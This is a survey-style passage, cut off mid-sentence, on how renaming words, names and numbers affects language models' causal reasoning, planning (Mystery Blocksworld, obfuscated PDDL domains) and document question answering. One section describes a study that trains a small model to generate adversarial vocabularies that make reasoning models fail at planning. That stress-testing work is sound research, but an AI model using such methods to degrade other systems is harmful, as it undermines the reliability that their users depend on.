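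GPT-5 wrote the systems, adding one variable at a time. Astorga and colleagues then had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, attempt questions about them, and fine-tuned it only on its own correct solutions. They started with two-variable systems and moved on to four, six and eight variables. The test systems had up to ten variables, and an answer counted as correct only if it gave the right value for every variable asked for, usually all of them. Guessing was therefore much less useful than on a yes/no question.

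| Model | Nonsense systems | Medical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after training | 40.6% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Both small models improved a little over half as much on medical systems as on nonsense ones. GPT-5.5 scored 16 points higher on medical systems than on nonsense ones, but GPT-5 generated the two sets separately, so they are not paired and the medical systems may be easier.

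The improvement also carried over to medical systems described in English instead of code. Training on nonsense code raised Qwen2.5-3B's score, averaged over the ten sizes, from 12% to 31%. Training on English descriptions of nonsense systems instead raised it only to 19%, while training on code and then on English gave the best result, 34%. Even the model trained on both was right only 21% of the time on systems with ten variables, compared with 2% for the untrained model.

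Training a model on nonsense and then testing it on sensible questions avoids an ambiguity in the usual test. A model trained on ordinary text may do worse on nonsense because it cannot use remembered facts, or because it has trouble with the strings themselves. But if training on nonsense improves a model's answers about medicine, the model cannot have improved by learning medical facts from that training, which contained none. It must have learned something that applies to both, such as how to follow a change through a chain of causes.

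The model may also have learned less interesting skills, such as tracing a program or setting out an answer, though its better scores on English descriptions make it less likely that these explain all of the transfer. The transfer also doesn't show that the model ignores its medical knowledge. In one of the medical systems, a patient with no vaccination history has a "naive" immune status, which a model could know already. A stricter test would reverse such rules, so that vaccinated patients were classed as naive, and check whether the trained model still followed them. Astorga and colleagues caution that correct answers do not prove that a model represents causal mechanisms internally.

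Meaningless names alone did not produce the improvement. Astorga and colleagues also trained the model on nonsense systems from a simple generator in which every variable followed the same logical rule. On counterfactual questions from four outside sources, the resulting models averaged 11% and 12%, depending on the rule, compared with 11% before training and 18% after training on GPT-5's more varied systems. The study has no comparison model trained on equally varied systems with sensible names, so it cannot show whether the nonsense names helped.

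Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on sensible, anti-sense and nonsense causal problems together. The model reached 93.5% accuracy on CaLM, a benchmark that requires numerical as well as yes-or-no answers, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's o3. The training problems closely resembled the benchmark because Chen and colleagues constructed them by the same method. The result shows how much a fairly small model can gain from practice on such problems, but not which of the three kinds of problem it learned most from.

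## Planning with renamed actions and objects

The answer to a planning problem is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Guessing a sequence of ten actions almost never works, and a program can check every step of a proposed plan. Planning is therefore a stricter test than the yes/no questions about logic and causation.

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand that can hold one block at a time has to rearrange blocks that stand on a table or on one another. The four actions are picking up a block from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, which are facts that the action makes true or false.

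Mystery Blocksworld is the Blocksworld puzzle with different names. The idea comes from Mystery, an older planning problem by Drew McDermott, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). The new names can be misleading English words or random strings. The table shows the action of picking up a block in each vocabulary, based on the prompts in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). The random strings have 16 characters, but the table gives only the first four.

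| | Ordinary | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up block A | Attack object a | u64y object_0 |
| Preconditions | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | Province a, planet a, harmony | tv30 object_0, af9t object_0, cql4 |
| Becomes true | The hand is holding A | Pain a | a46z object_0 |
| Becomes false | All three preconditions | All three preconditions | All three preconditions |

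Suppose a blue block is on top of an orange one and the goal is to have the orange block on top of the blue one. The plan is to unstack the blue block, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the blue one. In the misleading version, the blue block becomes object b and the orange block becomes object c. Object b craves object c at the start, and the goal is for object c to crave object b. The plan is then to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b.

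These strange words don't contradict common knowledge as directly as "Malta is larger than France" does. An attack ends harmony and causes pain, as one would expect, but so does a feast, and succumbing restores harmony. A model has no remembered plan for attacking provinces that would give a wrong answer, so the problems are closer to nonsense items than to conflict items.

### Why a classical planner is unaffected

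A classical planner is a program that searches for a plan, starting from a formal description of the problem. The usual language for these descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The planner treats a situation as a set s of true facts. An action a is possible if all its preconditions are in s, and it leads to the new situation

(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(a) the facts that it makes true.

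The planner checks whether names match and does not use their meanings. A one-to-one renaming preserves every match, so it leaves the valid plans unchanged, just as it leaves valid arguments valid. Fast Downward, a well-known classical planner, solved all 600 problems in each of the three versions, with the same average time of 0.265 seconds.

### Early scores on Mystery Blocksworld

The 600 problems come from *PlanBench*, a benchmark by Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022). It covers eight skills, including checking plans and revising them after an unexpected change, but most later work uses only the problems that require producing a plan. The Blocksworld problems have three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps to solve.

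| Model | Ordinary | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one worked example | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one worked example | 57.6% | 3.1% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no example | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-preview, no example | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

The GPT-4 scores are from Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in a paper also called *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, and the others are from the 2024 study. As of September 2024, no ordinary language model in that study had reached 5% on the misleading version. Valmeekam and colleagues took this as evidence that such models essentially retrieve their plans. o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, was the first to do much better, but it still lost almost half its accuracy when the words changed. Its accuracy also fell outside Blocksworld. *Planning in Strawberry Fields*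 (2024) reports that it solved 94% of package-delivery problems and 52% of a newly renamed version.

The early comparisons changed the prompt format as well as the names. The ordinary prompt explains the rules in fluent sentences about a hand and some blocks, while the misleading prompt lists the facts that each action requires and changes. The random strings came in a third format, so the strings themselves may not be the only reason o1-preview did worse on them than on the misleading words. A safety filter rated Gemini 1.5 Pro's exchange on the misleading version as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain", so the model has no score on that version.

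The format could make a large difference. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the problems in PDDL with worked examples, and it solved 22.3% of the misleading version. When the model also checked and revised its own plans, it solved 37.8%. It still did much better on the ordinary version, solving 49.8% without self-critique and 89.3% with it. A score near zero evidently depended on how researchers had set up the test as well as on the model.

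Even when the prompt supplied a full translation, explaining for example that attacking an object means picking up a block from the table, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems. It had to translate the problem, find a plan and translate the plan back, and apparently it could not reliably combine these steps.

Fine-tuning a model on the ordinary version of a puzzle can make it keep using the original words after they have been renamed. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model trained to write plans produced no valid ones for a renamed Blocksworld it had not seen in training. It tended to answer with the original actions instead of those in the new description.

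### Frontier models on 360 new problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested much stronger models on much harder problems. They took eight domains, or types of planning problem, from the 2023 International Planning Competition:

- Blocksworld
- Childsnack: making and serving sandwiches to children, some with allergies
- Floortile: robots painting a pattern on floor tiles
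- Miconic: an elevator taking passengers to their floors
- Rovers: planetary vehicles collecting samples and sending back data
- Sokoban: pushing boxes to marked places on a grid
- Spanner: collecting spanners and tightening nuts at a gate
- Transport: delivering packages by vehicle

Each domain had 45 new problems, so no model could have seen the solutions in training. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks, and some problems had plans of more than 1,000 steps. For each problem, the model received a description in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The program VAL then checked the plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

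In the obfuscated version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and predicates (the properties and relations used to state facts). Both versions were in PDDL, so they matched each other more closely than the ordinary and misleading prompts in PlanBench did.

| System | Standard | Obfuscated | Net share of solved problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
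| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the standard problems than Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won a track of the 2023 competition and had 30 minutes per problem. It solved nearly as many of the obfuscated problems as the planner did. An early model that had only retrieved familiar Blocksworld plans could not have done this. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, failed on every obfuscated problem.

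The last column is more informative here than the paired gap. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a paired gap of about 5 percentage points on the 360 problems, but renaming reduced the number of problems GPT-4.1 solved to zero and the number Gemini 2.5 Pro solved by about an eighth.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's net loss of 14 problems includes at least 18 losses and 4 gains, based on the totals for the eight domains. If there were no others, the 95% confidence interval for the paired gap would run from about 1 to 6 points. Additional losses and gains would widen the interval, and some are likely because a model with one attempt per problem can succeed or fail partly by luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, solved 31 of the standard Spanner problems and 41 of the obfuscated ones.

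Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smaller loss, but it used substantially more reasoning tokens, the chunks of text in its chain of thought, on the obfuscated problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. It might have solved a few of the lost problems with a higher limit, though Corrêa and colleagues do not report how many failures coincided with the limit.

Other reasoning models show the same pattern. o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld problem, 83 seconds with misleading words and 111 seconds with random strings, while Fast Downward's running time did not change. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot-planning system built on Qwen3-32B needed a larger reasoning allowance to exceed 70% accuracy on the misleading version. Accuracy alone can therefore make a model look less sensitive to names than it is.

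### Recognising a disguised domain

A model can still recognise a type of problem when the particular problem is new and its names are random. Sokoban, for example, still has a grid and objects that move only when pushed, whatever the description calls them. A model that identifies Sokoban from this structure can apply what it has learned about the game, such as useful strategies, to a puzzle it has never seen.

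Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought to see whether the model identified the planning domains despite the renaming. It consistently identified four of them from their structure and never identified the other four.

| Domain | Recognised? | Standard | Obfuscated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 | −3 |
| Floortile | Yes | 25 | 18 | −7 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 | −1 |
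| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| Childsnack | No | 44 | 40 | −4 |
| Miconic | No | 36 | 35 | −1 |
| Rovers | No | 16 | 15 | −1 |
| Spanner | No | 45 | 44 | −1 |

In the four domains it never recognised, the model solved 141 standard problems and 134 obfuscated ones. If its success had depended on identifying the domain, it should have solved far fewer of the obfuscated problems. This is the best evidence in the study that the model can plan from a formal description alone. It is not conclusive, because a chain of thought may omit some of what influences a model's answer, and a model could use a familiar strategy without naming the domain it came from.

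Gemini 3.1 Pro's net loss in the four domains it recognised was also seven problems, but it might have lost more there if it had not recognised them. Hiding the names lowered other models' scores most in these domains. GPT-5 solved 41% fewer problems in them and 17% fewer in the other four, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 76% and 24% fewer, respectively.

Recognising Sokoban behind random strings requires inference from structure, which is fairly impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the planning that follows is new. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. The method works for any number of blocks, so knowing it is more useful than remembering individual plans, but a model that applies it has less to work out.

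### Renaming a few symbols at a time

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, on 40 small Blocksworld problems. The researchers replaced a growing share of the action and predicate names with meaningless ones. The problems and their shortest solutions stayed the same.

| Names replaced | Valid plans out of 40 | Success rate |
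|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% |

The model never refused to answer. It failed by writing malformed actions or actions whose preconditions were not met. The checking program rejected any action name missing from the renamed description, so a correct plan that used the old word "stack" would have counted as a failure. The study does not separate these naming errors from real planning errors.

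With only 40 problems, the small rise at the end is not meaningful, and the shape of the decline between the two ends is uncertain. The overall fall of 11 problems is probably real, because all five conditions used the same problems. In another comparison in the same paper, Qwen 2.5-72B did slightly better with renaming, solving 35% of fully renamed problems and 30% of ordinary ones. That comparison used two separately generated, unmatched samples of 40 problems, so the first experiment is better evidence.

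Qwen 2.5-72B lost about 40% of its successes on these small problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6% on problems that were often far larger. The difference between the models is the most likely reason. Qwen 2.5-72B is not a reasoning model, and neither is GPT-4.1, which lost all of its successes. Qwen also had much less room to work, with its whole output limited to 2,048 tokens. Its prompt included instructions to think step by step but also to output only the final plan, which may have made it less likely to write out the changing situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro could respond to unfamiliar names by reasoning for longer. Debnath and colleagues make no claim about frontier models, and their result does not contradict the findings of Corrêa and colleagues.

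### Names chosen to cause failure

Random strings are only one way to rename actions and objects, and other names may be harder. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* lists 20 sets of names for Mystery Blocksworld, including "open, close, connect, disconnect" and "chop, serve, season, taste". In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to find names that make other models fail.

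The small model proposed a full set of names, and a version of DeepSeek tried to solve a problem that used them. The small model received a reward if the plan failed and another if the new names were far in meaning from the old ones. A conventional solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution. The researchers then tried the names on two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The table gives their success rates on Blocksworld with a single attempt, and with up to three attempts and a report of the errors after each failure.

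| Names | R1, one attempt | R1, with feedback | o4-mini, one attempt | o4-mini, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| Random English words | 56% | 80% | 44% | 52% |
| From the small model before training | 55% | 96% | 72% | 80% |
| From the small model after training | 33% | 76% | 40% | 44% |

Both models did much worse with the trained model's names than with the original names, but random words hurt o4-mini almost as much. The untrained model had been prompted to produce deceptive names, but its names did less damage than random ones.

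These results are close to the worst case, because the training favored names that made the models fail. They show that R1 and o4-mini do not plan from structure alone, but they do not measure the effect of an ordinary renaming. The trained names may also trigger weaknesses that have little to do with meaning, such as confusion between similar words. Both models are older than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in these comparisons, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

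Feedback helped R1 considerably, which suggests that many of its failures were recoverable. In a further experiment, an agent had to reach an object on a simple grid task. Obadinma and Zhu first asked R1 to work out what each misleading name stood for, then gave it the problem again with its own translations in place of the names. R1 recovered most of the meanings and planned well, even with names that had usually made it fail. It could evidently do each step separately, but it often failed when it had to interpret the names and plan at the same time.

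GPT-4 had done badly even with a translation in the prompt, though it still had to write its plan in the misleading words. Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the hidden domain without being asked. This may have helped it with Blocksworld or Sokoban, but it cannot explain how the model solved 134 obfuscated problems in domains it never recognised.

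## Documents and stories with replaced names

A formal planning problem states every relevant fact, and the particular blocks in it are rarely described elsewhere. But most documents are about companies, politicians, disasters or television characters that appear many times in a model's training data. A model asked about the Apollo program can find the answer in the accompanying article or recall it from training. Researchers replace the names to measure how much recall contributes to the model's answers.

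### Statements the models already knew

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B pairs of short statements about the same two things and asked whether the second statement followed from the first. In a separate prompt, they asked each model whether the second statement was true. If the model's answer was yes, they treated the statement as attested, meaning that the training text probably contained it in some form.

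One experiment replaced the first statement with a random one that did not support the second. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply "George Bush is a politician from Texas." All three models wrongly accepted such inferences more often when the second statement was attested, by a factor of 1.9 to 2.2 depending on the model.

Next they restored the original statements and changed the names. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that half of the inferences are correct, which follows if every pair of statements appears in both directions.

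| Names | Example of a first statement | Correct inferences accepted | Incorrect inferences accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | India exports tons of rice | 92% | 56% | 68% |
| Type labels | Location X exports tons of food Y | 76% | 41% | 68% |
| Rare real names | Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies | 67% | 35% | 66% |
| Common real names | Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith | 55% | 25% | 65% |

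McKenna and colleagues emphasise the third column, and conclude that models use names to look up stored statements. The calculated columns also show that familiar names mostly made GPT-3.5 more likely to accept an inference, whether or not it was correct. With new names, it accepted far fewer correct inferences but also far fewer incorrect ones, so its accuracy hardly changed.

That readiness lowered scores on conflict items. For example, "Google owns YouTube" does not imply "Google bought YouTube", although both statements are true. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect system scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85 when memory agreed with the right answer and 11 when it did not. With type labels, the two scores were 67 and 19, so the gap shrank from 74 points to 48. It shrank much more for LLaMA (from 57 points to 18) and PaLM (from 48 to 12).

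Changing the names did not remove every association. The models also tended to accept an inference when the second statement used a more common expression than the first, as in a step from "sprint" to "run". This is often a good guess because general words are more common than specific ones, but it relies on word frequency rather than inference. The tendency became stronger when type labels replaced the names. A later paper, *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024), used the preference for attested statements by having a model generate true alternatives to a question and treating its answers to those as extra evidence.

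Invented strings had a different effect in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas, 2024). Each of its 112 questions came with two facts that a model had to combine. The researchers scrambled the letters of names that were answers and turned dates into gibberish. LLaMA 2-13b's score, which measured word overlap with the right answer, fell from 74 to 49, while Flan-T5's was steady at 96 and 97. Mehrafarin and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 may have learned to combine facts when its developers fine-tuned it on similar problems. But Flan-T5 also scored 95 on the ordinary questions when it saw only the second fact, which usually contained the answer, so it may just have been finding and copying the right string.

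### A hundred documents and their fictitious variants

*MemoReason* (September 2026) applies the same idea to whole documents and is the most careful test of this kind so far. Its 100 documents are mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics, in nine categories that include space missions, companies, natural disasters and banking rules. Each document has 12 questions, one for every combination of four question types and three kinds of answer.

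The question types are:

- lookup, where the document states the answer
- arithmetic on numbers in the document
- temporal reasoning about dates, ages or durations
- inference of any other kind

Replacing the names and numbers in a document may change the answer to a question or leave it the same. If the document doesn't contain the answer, the model should reply that it cannot be determined.

A program produced the ten fictitious variants of each document, following written rules. If an article mentioned fourteen casualties (nine injured and five dead), the new numbers also had to add up. Events had to stay in order, and new values had to be plausible, which ruled out an age of 800, for example. The annotators also toned down descriptions that would identify a person, such as "the greatest sprinter".

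An AI agent drafted the annotations, rules and questions, and 15 people with relevant expertise checked them. They changed almost half of the question-answer pairs, and the work took about 200 hours. A later audit found and corrected subtle problems in 15 more questions. The invented names had to be pronounceable, and searches of Wikipedia and the web confirmed that they did not already exist.

Nine models took the test and had to reply with only the answer, although some could reason privately first. The table's first two columns of figures cover all questions. The other three give the change in percentage points on questions whose answers differ between the versions.

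| Model | Original | Fictitious | Arithmetic | Temporal | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | −7.2 | −6.7 | −9.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | −4.7 | −7.4 | −11.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | −5.3 | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | −4.8 | −4.8 | −11.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 89.08% | 86.34% | −6.5 | −2.6 | −10.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | −6.9 | −4.6 | −8.1 |
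| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | −3.0 | −4.1 | −12.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | −1.4 | −15.6 | −7.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | −4.0 | −3.7 | −15.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, was the most accurate on both versions. Its accuracy fell by 3.37 points, raising its share of wrong answers from 4.3% to 7.7%. When the answers changed with the document, all nine models did significantly worse on the three reasoning types combined.

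Scores fell most on inference questions, by an average of 11 points, compared with 6 on temporal and 5 on arithmetic questions. *MemoReason* attributes this to models getting a lot of arithmetic practice during training and to temporal questions following a few recurring patterns, while inference questions are too varied for pattern matching. This explanation is plausible but untested. Scores on lookup questions also fell, by 5.5 points on average, so some of the loss must come from reading the unfamiliar document, before any reasoning starts.

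Accuracy fell less on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same. The average drop was about 2 points, and only three models had a clear one. A further test of three models changed names separately from numbers and dates, using all the questions with unchanged answers, including lookup questions. OLMo 3 7B Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed and almost nothing when only the numbers and dates did. But Qwen3.5 35B-A3B lost 4.5 points from the new numbers and dates and had no clear loss from the new names.

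The training text of the OLMo models is public, so the original names can be counted in it. For OLMo 3 7B Think, the correlation between these counts and the size of the gap was −0.10, which is not distinguishable from zero. But averaging over all the names in a document is a crude measure of familiarity, and nearly all of these topics are famous.

### Half-changed documents

A model has few stored facts to draw on when a document is fully fictitious. A partly changed document can mislead it more easily, for example by putting a real astronaut on an invented mission in the wrong year. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a text contradicts what the model has stored about a familiar subject.

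*MemoReason* tested seven models on documents in which a program had replaced between 10% and 90% of the names, numbers and dates. Accuracy fell as the share replaced rose towards half, reached its lowest point between 50% and 80%, and then recovered slightly in six of the models. Claude's accuracy fell from 95.67% on the originals to 91.88% with 80% replaced, then rose to 92.30% with everything replaced.

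The recall-or-infer model predicts a dip like this, because remembering a wrong answer does more harm than remembering none. But the recoveries were only 0.4 to 0.9 points, and *MemoReason* does not show that they are statistically significant. If the dip is real, conflict with memory lowered these models' scores much less than the loss of familiar content did.

### More reasoning, same gap

The version of OLMo 3 that writes a chain of thought scored 15.0 points higher than the version that does not on reasoning questions about the original documents, and 12.6 points higher on those about the fictitious ones. Its paired gap between original and fictitious documents was therefore 2.4 points larger.

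The two versions differ in their training, so a cleaner comparison is one model with different amounts of reasoning. GPT-OSS 20B has three settings.

| Reasoning effort | Original | Fictitious | Paired gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 points |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 points |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 points |

Medium effort was better than low effort on both versions, and high effort was worse than medium. The gap between the versions was significant at every effort setting, but its size did not differ significantly across the three settings. In planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned for longer about unfamiliar names and lost little performance. With these documents, extra reasoning helped GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller model, at least as much on the familiar versions as on the renamed ones.

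### What the wrong answers were

If models ignore the document and recall a stored answer, their wrong answers on fictitious variants should often match the original facts. *MemoReason* found few such errors. It reports shortcut rates of 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions, which it describes as shares of the wrong answers.

The true shares may be higher, because the published rates appear to be averages over questions. Six of the nine models have a rate of exactly 1.0% on lookup questions, although each gave between 41 and 80 wrong answers. A single match among 41 wrong answers would be 2.4%. A rate of 1.0% would result if each model had one question in 100 on which all its errors repeated the original fact, and if the questions it never missed counted as zero.

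The averages still put an upper limit on the share of wrong answers that were shortcuts, meaning answers that gave the original fact. Claude's average of 2.0% over 300 reasoning questions is equivalent to six questions on which every error was a shortcut. Each question has ten variants, so at most 60 of Claude's 325 wrong answers, or 18%, could have been shortcuts. The limit is lower for the other eight models.

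Invented names may not remind a model of the original facts, leaving it nothing to repeat, so *MemoReason* also tested four of the models with the real names kept and only the numbers and dates changed. The rates of repetition were again low, between 2.0% and 3.2%. By the same calculation, repetition accounts for at most 28% of Claude's errors in this test, so it was still not the main source of error.

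These results are strong evidence against the claim that models recall answers instead of reasoning, at least for questions about a document they are given. Claude answered 89% of the reasoning questions correctly on variants where the stored answer was wrong. It answered about 97% correctly on the originals, so it can have needed recall for only about 8 questions in 100.

These results do not rule out recall. On an original document, the remembered answer is correct, so an analysis of wrong answers cannot detect it. Claude may have recalled some answers there that it could not work out from the text, or familiar names may have helped it less directly. *MemoReason* does not establish the mechanism.

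### The unmatched questions in CofCA

An earlier benchmark, *CofCA* (2024), had reported a much larger gap. Wu, Yang and colleagues had a language model replace names and phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording, and had people check the results. Each passage received three new questions, which required two, three and four steps respectively.

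For comparison, Wu and colleagues drew 900 questions from three existing sets based on Wikipedia. GPT-4 gave exactly the expected answer to 69.9% of the questions from HotpotQA, one of these sets, but to 53.1% of the two-step questions about altered passages. They attribute the difference to memory and argue that results on the existing sets are inflated.

*MemoReason*'s main objection is that one group of questions may be harder than the other. It adds that without a matching original, nobody can check whether a wrong answer repeats the original fact.

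Wu and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, which supports the objection. They altered another 300 passages, taken from HotpotQA itself, and used only two-step questions.

| Passages | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Original HotpotQA | 71.4% | 78.4% |
| Names and phrases replaced | 65.6% | 71.6% |
| Also translated and back-translated | 63.5% | 68.2% |

GPT-4's gap is now 8 points instead of 17, and rewording accounts for 2 of the 8. More than half of the original gap therefore probably had little to do with memory. The other 6 points, from replacement alone, are of the same order as the falls in *MemoReason*, although the questions may still not have been identical.

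### Characters under other names

The largest drop from changing names comes from television scripts. Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, studied six tasks about fictional characters. They first compared three ways to disguise a script, here applied to Monica from the sitcom *Friends*:

- masking, which turns Monica into "Speaker 0"
- a name from the same culture, such as Sally
- a name from another culture, such as Bojing

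Jiang and Ferraro tested which way of disguising names best hid a passage's source by asking GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 to identify the source of 200 passages from 40 series, films and novels. All three models recognised many of the originals. Names from another culture reduced recognition the most, more than masking did, so they used such names in the main experiment. The table gives results for two of the models. Scoring differs between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

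| Task | GPT-4o: original | New names | Llama 3.3 70B: original | New names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess who is speaking | 78.2 | 32.0 | 61.4 | 31.9 |
| Link mentions of the same character | 58.3 | 49.6 | 56.7 | 48.3 |
| Answer questions about a dialogue | 44.3 | 38.6 | 45.7 | 42.9 |
| Summarise an episode | 37.5 | 28.7 | 40.1 | 25.9 |
| Find mentions of the culprit | 50.1 | 32.9 | 48.3 | 34.7 |
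| Choose a personality trait | 56.0 | 52.0 | 62.0 | 46.0 |

Jiang and Ferraro take the 46-point fall in the first row as a sign that GPT-4o had memorised the scripts word for word. The model had certainly used knowledge of the series, but guessing the speaker requires such knowledge. A fan recognises a line of Sheldon's in *The Big Bang Theory* because it sounds like Sheldon, without having memorised it. Once Sheldon has become Jie Zhang, the reader can't learn from a short dialogue what he is like. The replacement has removed a premise, as it did in the item about gruds and abmes. The researchers tried to restore the premise with short descriptions of the characters, but these made little difference.

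The other tasks rely more on the text, and scores on most of them fall much less. GPT-4o lost 6 points on questions about a dialogue, where the answer is a phrase in the dialogue. This loss is close to those in *MemoReason*.

Jiang and Ferraro write that their replacement names keep each character's gender, but their list for *Friends* gives Monica the man's name Bojing and Joey the woman's name Cuixia. Where the script still uses "she" for Monica, the new name may be confusing as well as unfamiliar.

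The paper's check with human readers does not settle whether the new names make the questions harder. Three people answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the original names and then the same 100 with new names. The paper's main text gives the largest change in accuracy as 2.2 points, but its appendix gives it as 7.2 points, a drop for the one participant who already knew the series. Everyone saw the original version first and could remember their earlier answers, so the check would tend to understate any difficulty the new names caused.

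Instructions affected scores less than new names did. With instructions to retrieve the speaker directly from memory, GPT-4o scored about the same as with no such instructions. With instructions to rely on relationships, events and personality instead, its score fell from 78 to about 70. This suggests that it had been using memory by default and could not, or did not, stop entirely when instructed to.

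### Right answers with wrong steps

*Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark that builds knowledge conflicts into a combination of a table, a passage of text and a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts about linked entities. In the paper's example, the table gives London as the capital of France, the passage about London places it in the USA, and the graph contains an altered fact about the USA. A question that starts from France leads through all three sources to an answer that is false in the real world.

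These replacements are real names of the right type, so the items are anti-sense, whereas *MemoReason*'s are fictitious. The set has 10,130 questions, and items average more than 8,000 tokens. Chu and colleagues scored the final answer and, separately, whether the model named the right entities before reaching it. The table shows scores for five of the 14 models, averaged over the six possible orders of the three sources.

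| Model | Right answer | Right steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.2% | 65.1% |
| o3 | 85.0% | 79.9% |
| Grok-4.3 | 78.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3% | 20.5% |

The better models followed chains of false statements about familiar places most of the time, which a system that mainly recalled facts could not do. It is unknown how much the conflict with real facts lowered their accuracy, because these results have no matched version with the true facts. The long inputs and three different formats would cause some errors even without that conflict.

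All 14 models got the answer right more often than the steps. Wu and colleagues had found something similar in *CofCA* by asking about each step separately. GPT-3.5 answered 31% of the two-step questions correctly, but got at least one intermediate question wrong in more than half of those cases. Both groups conclude that a model can answer correctly even when its reasoning is faulty.

Memory probably does not explain these cases, since the expected answers contradict real-world facts or do not occur in the real world. A model could instead find a likely answer in the text without following the whole chain, as Flan-T5 seems to have done with the second fact. It could also follow the chain correctly but report it badly, or name an intermediate entity in a form that the scoring does not accept.

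Chu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 8,000 of their own questions. Its accuracy rose from 49% to between 88% and 91%, depending on the method, higher than any of the 14 models scored without such training. The training and test questions come from the same procedure, so the model may have learned where in the three sources the altered links tend to be. Its score on the test questions is no longer a good measure of how it would handle a document that contradicts its memory in some other way.

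## What happens inside a model when the words change

A model's written steps do not always match how it reached its answer. Some researchers therefore compare how the model processes the different versions internally.

A language model passes the tokens of a text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. In the early layers, the vector for "attack" mostly reflects the word itself. Later layers add information from the context, such as a puzzle's rule that "attack" means picking up a block. A pattern of numbers that stands for something is called an internal representation.

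Researchers usually compare two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity:

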